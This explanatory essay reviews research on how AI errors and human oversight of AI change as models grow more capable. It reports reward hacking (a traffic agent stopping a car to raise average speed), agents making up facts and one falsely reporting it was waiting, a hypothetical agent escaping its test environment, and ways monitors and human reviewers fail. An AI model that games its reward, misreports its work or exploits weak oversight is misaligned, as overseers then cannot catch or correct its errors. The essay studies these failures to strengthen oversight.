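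Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repairing real software. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option.

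Errors were more incoherent on questions where a model reasoned longer, and in software repairs where an agent took more actions. Those tasks might have just been harder, so attempts at the same question were split into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about as accurate. By contrast, setting models to reason longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

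In a comparison of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As size increased, the remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

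The trend was clearer in a toy experiment in which researchers trained small neural networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, the networks improved more quickly at identifying the target than at moving towards it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues therefore expect that future systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They give two reasons, neither of which they tested directly. It is hard to train a system to pursue any one goal consistently, and random deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, which is often impossible because many real-world actions can't be undone.

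This prediction is about the mix of errors, not the amount of harm. Suppose an old model errs on 10% of tasks and half of those errors are inconsistent, while a new one errs on 1% and 90% of its errors are inconsistent. For every 100 tasks, inconsistent errors fall from 5 to 0.9 and consistent ones from 5 to 0.1. The new model's errors are much more incoherent, but it makes fewer of both kinds.

In the code-testing example, incoherence equals the pass rate, so it would rise as the agent improved even if nothing else about its failures changed. This might explain part of the rise on hard questions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because incoherence fell on easy questions as accuracy rose.

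Repeated attempts also make inconsistent errors easier to catch. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. The hosting company could likewise have its agent attempt each change twice. If the agent chooses a wrong setting at random in 1 change out of 100, two independent attempts will both be wrong only once in 10,000 changes, so the engineers could hold back any change on which the attempts disagree. A systematic mistake would get past this check because both attempts would make it. The check also has to happen before the agent acts, and Hägele and colleagues consider such averaging impractical for an agent acting step by step in the real world.

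All these models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026. Hägele and colleagues also assume that developers trained their models towards the right objective. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if the objective is wrong, because a capable model would reliably pursue the wrong objective.

### A flawed goal can cause a sudden change

An experiment from before the current generation of AI agents shows how this can happen. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers often can't measure what they really want, so they reward something similar that is easier to measure. Pan and colleagues set up nine such flawed rewards in four simulations and trained systems of different sizes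 on each. They then measured what the designers really wanted, which they call the true reward:

| Simulation | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell as systems grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Government response to COVID-19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The video game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" calls a sudden fall in performance on the intended goal a phase transition if the system's behaviour also changes in kind. In one traffic simulation, the system controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small systems learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there, which kept the average speed high.

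A reward based on average speed can rise even when one car is stopped. In an invented example, 20 cars all travel at 90 km/h after a merge, for an average of 90 km/h. If 19 cars instead travel at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average is 95 km/h, so the reward is higher even though one car never arrives.

A system can suddenly start exploiting a flaw in its reward even if its ability grows smoothly. It uses whichever strategy gets more reward, so its behaviour switches as soon as it can carry out the exploit. Until then, the flaw does no harm, and the reward and the true result may improve together. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of their simulations, even in cases where larger systems went on to exploit the flaw, so designers who checked that the reward tracked their real aim would have been reassured.

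The evidence that errors change suddenly is fairly weak. Pan and colleagues marked transitions on their graphs without setting a numerical threshold for how steep a fall in true reward had to be. Whether a change is harmful also depends on what counts as the true goal. In their COVID-19 simulation, the larger system imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because they also counted the political cost of restricting people before infections were visible.

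These systems did what the reward encouraged, so their failures are closer to misalignment than to honest mistakes. But honest errors could change abruptly for a similar reason, if a better model could do a task by a new method that had a flaw the old method lacked.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing each system's actions with those of a smaller, trusted system. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad system as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on one traffic problem but 45% on the COVID-19 problem. Another scored 88% on COVID-19 but 57% on a different traffic problem. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one problem. They tested each detector on only 10 to 23 systems per problem, and a detector of this kind can recognise a bad system only after someone has trained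 that system.

### Are sudden jumps an illusion of measurement?

Researchers have argued for years about whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on smaller models would not predict them.

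Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. Much of the evidence used all-or-nothing scores, in which an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as nonsense. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, the improvement looked smooth.

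Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every one right, and each new generation of the model halves its error rate on a single step:

| Generation | Errors per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 78% |

In the last column alone, the ability seems to appear from almost nothing between the first and third generations, but someone who measured single steps would see steady progress and could have predicted the rise.

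The jump can still be harmful, because real consequences are often all-or-nothing too. If an agent had to complete ten steps in a row to escape its test environment, it would succeed about 6 times in 1,000 in the first generation and 600 times in 1,000 in the fourth. A developer who counted only escapes would see almost none at first. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues shows that the danger may be easier to foresee than it looks, provided that the developer measures the right steps and knows how many there are and whether errors on them are independent.

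The argument also doesn't explain every abrupt change. The traffic system's true reward depended on average journey time, which isn't an all-or-nothing score, and the system's strategy really did change. The dispute is therefore partly about which cases to group together, since a steep rise in a score and a change of strategy can both look like a jump on a graph.

Researchers hadn't settled by 2026 whether AI errors change gradually or suddenly as capability rises. Two papers from that year deal with this uncertainty in different ways. Hägele and colleagues repeated their analysis with three definitions of error, to check that their pattern didn't depend on one of them, and got similar results each time. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, cite both sides of the dispute without choosing between them. They use "phase transition" only for a sharp drop between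 the settings they tested, and say they don't mean the kind found in physics.

### A task can outgrow an agent

Song and Cai made the task more demanding rather than the model more capable. On a long task, an agent has to keep track of the state of its environment, such as which files it has moved and which settings depend on others. They call this the agent's world model.

The study used three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms, getting through a building with locked doors, and running software tools in the right order. It varied how many facts the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. The simulator recorded the true situation at every step for comparison with the agent's own record.

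In the object-moving task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had 5 facts to track and never succeeded with 20 or more. A finer search placed the boundary at about 14 facts. Song and Cai counted a drop as a cliff only if a statistical test showed that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. They then looked for the boundary in other models:

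| Model | Facts tracked at the boundary |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |

The paper's figures don't clearly support its conclusion that stronger models reach the boundary later. GPT-4o mini did better than the larger GPT-4o, and both did better than the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. General capability would not have predicted where each model broke down.

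The cliff may also come partly from the scoring. If an agent must get all 40 steps of a task right, it succeeds 67% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, but only 13% of the time at 95%. A small loss of accuracy on each step is therefore enough to produce a steep drop, although Song and Cai argue that accumulating small errors would make success decline gradually as the task got harder, so a cliff must have another cause. Their evidence for a sharp drop also comes mainly from the object-moving task, which they chose as their main test partly because it showed one. In a trial, candidate tasks had to show a drop of at least 20 points, and this was the only task that met all their criteria. The other two tasks also went from success to failure as they grew.

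Song and Cai found that in failing runs near the boundary, the agent's record of the situation usually went wrong before the agent tried something impossible. The record failed first in 71% to 78% of runs, depending on the task and the model, and the impossible action came first in at most 3%. In the rest, both happened at the same step. In Claude Haiku 4.5's object-moving runs, the record was 84% accurate three steps before the first impossible action and 39% accurate when it happened. The median lead was two steps.

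This signal would be hard to use outside a simulation, where the true situation isn't available for comparison. The figures also come only from failed runs. If the agent's record often became inaccurate in successful runs and then recovered, an alarm based on it would go off too often.

Even so, the experiment shows how better models could lead to more failures. Suppose the hosting company's old agent can track 14 linked settings and the new one can track 19. If the company gave the old agent jobs with 10 settings and gives the new one jobs with 25, the new agent will fail much more often. The larger jobs exceed the new agent's limit, and its average score on a standard benchmark would not show this.

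### How an early mistake ruins a long run

The calculation for a 40-step task assumes that errors at each step are independent, but in real runs one early mistake often affects everything after it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

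Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on questions or programming tasks, looking for the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run. Most of these mistakes were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) or made-up facts and results (26%).

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, such as a web page that contradicted what an agent believed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the mistake. Usually an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and changed its next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition. Restarting from just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the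 others the fault was in the plan or the instructions, which the agents would have followed again.

A check at the end of a long run can be weak, partly because by then the mistake may have passed through several agents and look like an established fact. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have found the problem in 74% of the runs, although they didn't rerun any with such a reviewer.

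Some failures were unrelated to the agents' ability. In one part of the data, the model provider's content filter stopped 26 of the 58 runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A better model would not fix that fault, so a study that counted it as an agent's error would misjudge how errors change with capability.

The main findings depend on how Anthropic's Claude, a language model, classified the runs. Wang and colleagues haven't yet had people check its work, though the mistake it chose was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had one. Searching for the earliest mistake also shifts the typical position towards the start. Because every run in the sample had failed, the 72% doesn't measure how reliable such evidence would be as an alarm. The study doesn't compare weaker and stronger models, so it offers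 no evidence on whether agents get better at noticing their mistakes as they become more capable.

### Did anything warn of a sharp change?

A warning sign could predict a danger point only if it appeared in a model that still works well and showed that a more capable one will not. None of these studies found one. Pan and colleagues concluded that following visible trends is not enough, because the systems behaved well until they found the flaw. Song and Cai, and Wang and colleagues, describe signals that appear inside a single run that is already going wrong. Those signals could help someone stop that run, but they can't show whether the next model will be safe to release. Rudolph and Repenning's overloaded crews offer a better candidate, because their backlog grows before they collapse.

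Measuring single steps, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests, comes closest to a forecast. It could work for a failure that needs a known sequence of steps, such as getting past a particular barrier. It would not have worked for the stopped car, because how well a system merges doesn't show how close it is to discovering that it earns more reward by standing still. Someone could have found the flaw in the reward without training anything, by asking how average speed could rise while journeys got longer.

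Developers can test a current model on larger tasks than they plan to give it, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The hosting company, for example, can give its agent jobs twice as large as any it plans to assign and find out where the agent starts to fail. The company would have to repeat the test with every new model, since Song and Cai's results give little reason to expect that a newer model will handle larger jobs.

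## Do checks on an AI system weaken as it improves?

In the hosting company's example, the checks missed 1 error in 100 under the old model and 5 in 100 under the new one. Those numbers are fictional, but there are four reasons to expect a real company's checks to weaken too. People pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. A better system gives them more to read. They gain less by reading it, because they seldom find an error. And a system may come to know more than its reviewers, who can then see an error without recognising it.

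### Rare faults

When engineers automate a process, they usually leave a person to watch it and take over if it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation could add to the problems with human operators rather than remove them. In a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), she says that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. The operator gets less practice and needs time to switch from watching to controlling. Yet the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the system becomes more advanced, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) lists this as her first irony.

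Laboratory experiments support much of this. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well, so the others missed faults because they trusted the system while busy with other tasks.

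Rarity also matters. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for a knife:

| Images that contained a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The share of tools missed rose fourfold, but the number missed fell by more than 90% because there were fifty times fewer tools to miss. Some misses may have been hurried keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the higher miss rate for rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, though later experiments found it again with some kinds of target.

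Inattention therefore cancels part of the gain from a more accurate system. It can cancel all of it only if the check was good enough to begin with, because a check can't do worse than miss every error. If reviewers used to miss half of all errors, losing them only doubles the number that get through, and a model that errs a tenth as often more than makes up for that. The hosting company's checks missed only 1 error in 100, so they could get much worse. At a steady volume, more errors would get through with the new model than before if the checks missed more than 1 in 10.

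*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. AI products make a similar shift when they go from suggesting code to running it, though none of the experiments involved AI agents.

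An experiment with professional recruiters comes closer to present uses of AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to try as the AI they work with improves. In his experiment, 181 recruiters each assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked alone, and others had an AI system that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, according to an account from Harvard. Recruiters with a less accurate system were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically, and Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that those with a more accurate one spent less time on each résumé. But even the best system was wrong about 1% of the time, so the experiment shows how effort falls as accuracy rises, not how people handle a fault that appears once in 100,000 actions.

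Putting less effort into each project as an AI system improves can be the right choice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among several projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a larger AI system always raises total output, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project and take on more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they put in too little effort, and over some range a larger system lowers total output. However, the paper measures output by counting successful projects, so a catastrophe lowers it no more than any other failure does. A worker who maximizes this measure could still be checking too little to prevent disasters.

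### More work than people can review

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reduces the problem of volume to one condition. Reviewers can do their job properly only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. Suppose the hosting company's agent submits 2,000 changes a week and each takes six minutes to review. That is 200 hours, or full-time work for five engineers. If the agent submits three times as many, the engineers must either leave two thirds of the changes unread or spend two minutes on each.

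Better accuracy may not make up for a larger number of decisions. In Naito's example, a review agency receives three times as many applications because applicants now use AI in their development work, but it makes half as many mistakes per application. Harmful approvals rise by 50%, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. To keep them from rising, the agency would have to cut its error rate to a third of its original level. This calculation is not empirical evidence, and it leaves out any loss of care among reviewers who have three times as much to read.

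A one-time increase in reviewers only delays the overload when the work grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and a one-time 95% cut in the work delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth to 15% a year nearly doubles the time left before the overload. Naito therefore prefers limits on what people may submit.

The argument applies to institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The hosting company, by contrast, can tell its agent to make fewer changes. Naito also calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The best support for it in *Flow-by-Flow* is that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that cut the hours they had for each application. Those patents were less likely to be valid.

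*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the firm attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

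Applying the firm's review rates to its volume gives a rough picture:

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People wrote more reviews, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

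He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures would miss slow damage to the code and most rare, severe errors, so the check could have weakened a little or a lot.

The study also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those the firm attributed to AI were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get through it. So checks seem to have weakened because reviewers ran out of time and the firm began to route changes around them, not because reviewers trusted AI's work more. The firm was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what engineers could spend on the tools, so the volume of changes may grow more slowly at other firms.

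Software developers disagree about whether to resist this trend. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Much of the debate rests on vendors' claims and social media anecdotes.

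### Asking for more approvals

Many AI agents pause and ask a person to approve risky actions. If the person's attention is limited, asking more often could make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A fixed set of rules and a language model scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100. Actions at or above a chosen score went to a reviewer, and the rest went ahead. Turan then assumed a reviewer who tires:

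reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

This reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each review after that. If C is 25, reliability drops to 20% by the 65th review.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
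|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few actions for review lets dangerous ones go ahead unseen, and sending too many wears the reviewer out. The overloaded crews that Rudolph and Repenning describe fell behind as work piled up, whereas the reviewer Turan describes keeps up by approving actions carelessly.

The study had no human participants. Turan applied an assumed pattern of fatigue to real risk scores, and says that the result follows from that assumption. If the reviewer never tired, the safest policy in the model would be to send the reviewer every action. The actions were also deliberately difficult, and about two thirds needed a person's approval or a refusal, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work. Still, the model is a reason to test reviewers at different workloads before adding another approval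 step.

### Paying people to look

A reviewer who has enough time may still decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. The pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as the AI improves, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, summarized in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the logic and extend it. An employer can see whether the finished work is correct, but not how hard the reviewer looked. The AI gets a task wrong with probability p. A reviewer who makes an effort catches a share q of those errors, at a personal cost c in time and tedium. The employer pays R for every correct result. Making the effort raises the chance of a correct result by p × q, so it pays the reviewer only if

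R × p × q ≥ c, which means R ≥ c ÷ (p × q)

Suppose carefully checking a task costs the reviewer one dollar's worth of effort and catches 90% of errors. If the AI errs on one task in ten, the employer must pay the reviewer at least $11 for each correct result to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $111 if the AI errs on one task in 100, and to $1,111 if it errs on one in 1,000. The employer pays this on almost every task, since almost every result is correct. Checking only a random sample of the work doesn't help, because the reviewer then needs a proportionally larger reward for each result in the sample.

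Yin and colleagues prove that no payment based only on the accuracy of the work avoids this problem, and that the pay needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Better payment rules might still slow that growth. As errors fall from one in ten to one in 1,000, the minimum pay rises a hundredfold with a fixed reward, but the lower bound they prove for payment rules in general only triples, assuming the reviewer is indifferent to risk.

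The model also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the worst an employer can do is pay them nothing. An engineer who would be ashamed of a disaster, or lose a career over one, has other reasons to check the AI's work. Wharton's summary claims that professional norms alone can't sustain attention, but offers no measurements of how much they help. It adds that a company might reasonably respond by delaying better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or dropping human review and accepting occasional failures.

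Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks, and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 2% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of about $56 makes careful checking worthwhile in the example above. The expected cost is about $1 per task, however accurate the AI becomes. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

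Planted errors would also make faults less rare and let the employer estimate what share of errors reviewers miss. They work only if reviewers can't tell them from real errors, and the employer needs a reliable way to keep any that reviewers miss from going live.

### Reviewers who understand less than the system

More time, attention or pay won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave AI models chess-style ratings and measured how well weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games. They also calculated how often a chain of overseers, each a little stronger than the last, would succeed. For a system rated 400 points above the first overseer, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

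The systems in these games were trying to defeat their overseers, but ordinary errors aren't deliberately concealed, so the results probably overstate how often a weaker reviewer would miss them. In the debate game, the overseers improved as general ability rose while their opponents barely did, so a stronger system isn't harder to oversee in every setting.

People can also lose the understanding they had. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's ideas to AI agents. People who hand analysis over to an agent get less practice at it and lose track of what the agent is doing and why. The paper cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts were more likely to rely on AI too heavily in areas slightly outside their expertise, such as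 an unfamiliar programming language. This position paper draws on other people's studies, some of them early or based on self-reports, and doesn't measure how quickly reviewers lose their skill.

### Sending people only the difficult cases

One answer to fatigue is to have people check only some cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the confident cases alone and sent the uncertain ones to people. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* gives similar advice and adds that companies should make each inspection quicker and easier.

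This works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well. Suppose the hosting company's agent marks 10% of its changes as uncertain, and those changes contain 80% of its errors. If engineers review only those changes, errors are eight times as common in what they review as before, which should keep them alert. But the other 20% of errors go live unseen. If the engineers also miss 5% of the errors they do review, 24% of all errors get through. Reviewing only the uncertain changes is better only if engineers reviewing everything would miss more than 24%. The company's overworked engineers missed 5%, so the switch would let more errors through. Rabanser and colleagues also found that newer agents were no better at spotting their own failures on one benchmark, which is a further reason for caution.

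For catastrophic errors, it makes more sense to sort changes by consequence. The company could send people every change that might touch a backup and let the agent alter a website's colours unsupervised. This gives people fewer changes to review without relying on the agent's confidence. Someone still has to judge which actions are dangerous, and Turan's three simulated reviewers, all played by a language model, agreed only moderately about that. The scheme fails when a dangerous action looks harmless, as when deleting an old file removes the only copy of a customer's records.

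### Fewer errors to catch

If newer models break rules less often, as they did in the customer-service tests, weaker checks may not matter much, since even a careless reviewer will miss few errors when there are few to find. But a falling error rate can be misleading, because developers can correct only the errors they know about.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the checks catch 90 of them. The developer studies those 90 and trains the next model, which makes only 40 errors of that kind. Total errors fall from 100 to 50, but the next model still makes the 10 that the checks miss. The checks now miss 20% of errors instead of 10%, although the reviewers are as careful as ever. If the company then doubles the amount of work it gives the model, 20 errors get through instead of 10.

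Mitchell and colleagues describe one way this could get worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so if a tired reviewer approves a bad action, training may teach the next model to repeat it.

### When the reviewer and the system err together

A company that has run out of human reviewers can use AI to check AI. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that imperfect AI reviewers are still useful because their lapses differ from people's. For example, an AI system doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift. Suppose a person spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory, an AI system spots 70%, and their misses are unrelated. Adding the AI system cuts the share of hazards missed from 20% to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The gain is larger if the person is tired and spots only half, because the share missed then falls from 50% to 15%.

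These figures assume that the person's misses and the AI's are unrelated, and Radpour warns that the danger is greatest when they are related. If the person stops looking and reports only what the AI reports, the pair misses 30% of hazards, compared with the 20% the person would miss alone. If the person does this more than about 58% of the time and looks independently otherwise, the pair misses more hazards than the person would alone.

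An AI reviewer can share the mistakes of the AI system it checks, especially if both are copies of one model or learned from similar data. Hägele and colleagues' results imply that a second attempt by the same model catches random slips but repeats systematic mistakes. If an agent wrongly believes that a folder is a spare copy, a reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistake. The software firm that He and colleagues describe faces this risk, since AI now writes most of its code and reviews 84% of its pull requests. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers.

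Naito rejects AI review in high-stakes work. Naito's stronger argument is that a person who signs off on what an unchecked AI reviewer has approved is certifying something that no person has examined. Naito also argues that a fallible reviewer must itself be reviewed, which leads back to a person. On its own, that argument would require endless review of human reviewers too, since people are also fallible, and nobody demands that.

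What matters for two checks in a row is how often the second misses an error that the first has already missed:

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If an engineer and an AI reviewer each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. That rises to 5% if the AI reviewer misses half of the errors the engineer missed. Testing each check separately would not reveal this overlap, as with the shared blind spot in the Swiss cheese example.

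The hosting company could test its AI reviewer by collecting real errors that got past its engineers and counting how many the reviewer finds. It could also make the agent and the reviewer less likely to share mistakes by using a reviewer from a different developer, and by having the reviewer inspect the servers themselves instead of the agent's account of its work. A different developer's model may still have learned from much of the same text, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

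## Can testing show that a catastrophic error is rare enough?

A company that doubts its reviewers could try to show, before relying on an AI system, that the system almost never makes a catastrophic error. Running the system many times and counting the failures works well for common errors, but very rare ones require an impractical number of runs, as aviation engineers worked out long before AI agents existed.

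### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can rule out such a high p with 95% confidence. The limit is where the chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

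If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at that confidence level. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials if there is one failure.

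The hosting company's new system makes 100 million changes a year, so even a very low rate can mean many failures:

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

If the company will accept one catastrophe in ten years, it needs the test in the last row, which covers three billion changes, or 30 years of the system's work.

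A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once, which makes AI much cheaper to test than an aircraft. But somebody has to judge each result. If an engineer took six minutes to check each of three million changes, the job would take 150 years of full-time work. A program could check them faster, but would detect only the failures its author had thought of.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Testing fifty rewordings of one request reveals less than testing fifty different requests, because the system will probably handle the rewordings alike.

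### Software too reliable to test

Some aircraft systems must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to check this. A system that just meets this limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

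Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two shortcuts. In the first, testers fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

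The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is hard to prove. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. A company that multiplies its engineers' miss rate by its AI reviewer's is also assuming independence.

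Their argument has one exception. If a system makes only one decision a day, and testers can run ten decisions a second, they could test it to the aviation standard in about 16 months. A few uses of AI might be like this, if a program can check whether each decision is right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident someone should be after a clean run. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program:

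chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of clean hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million without an error must have more or less expected that before the test.

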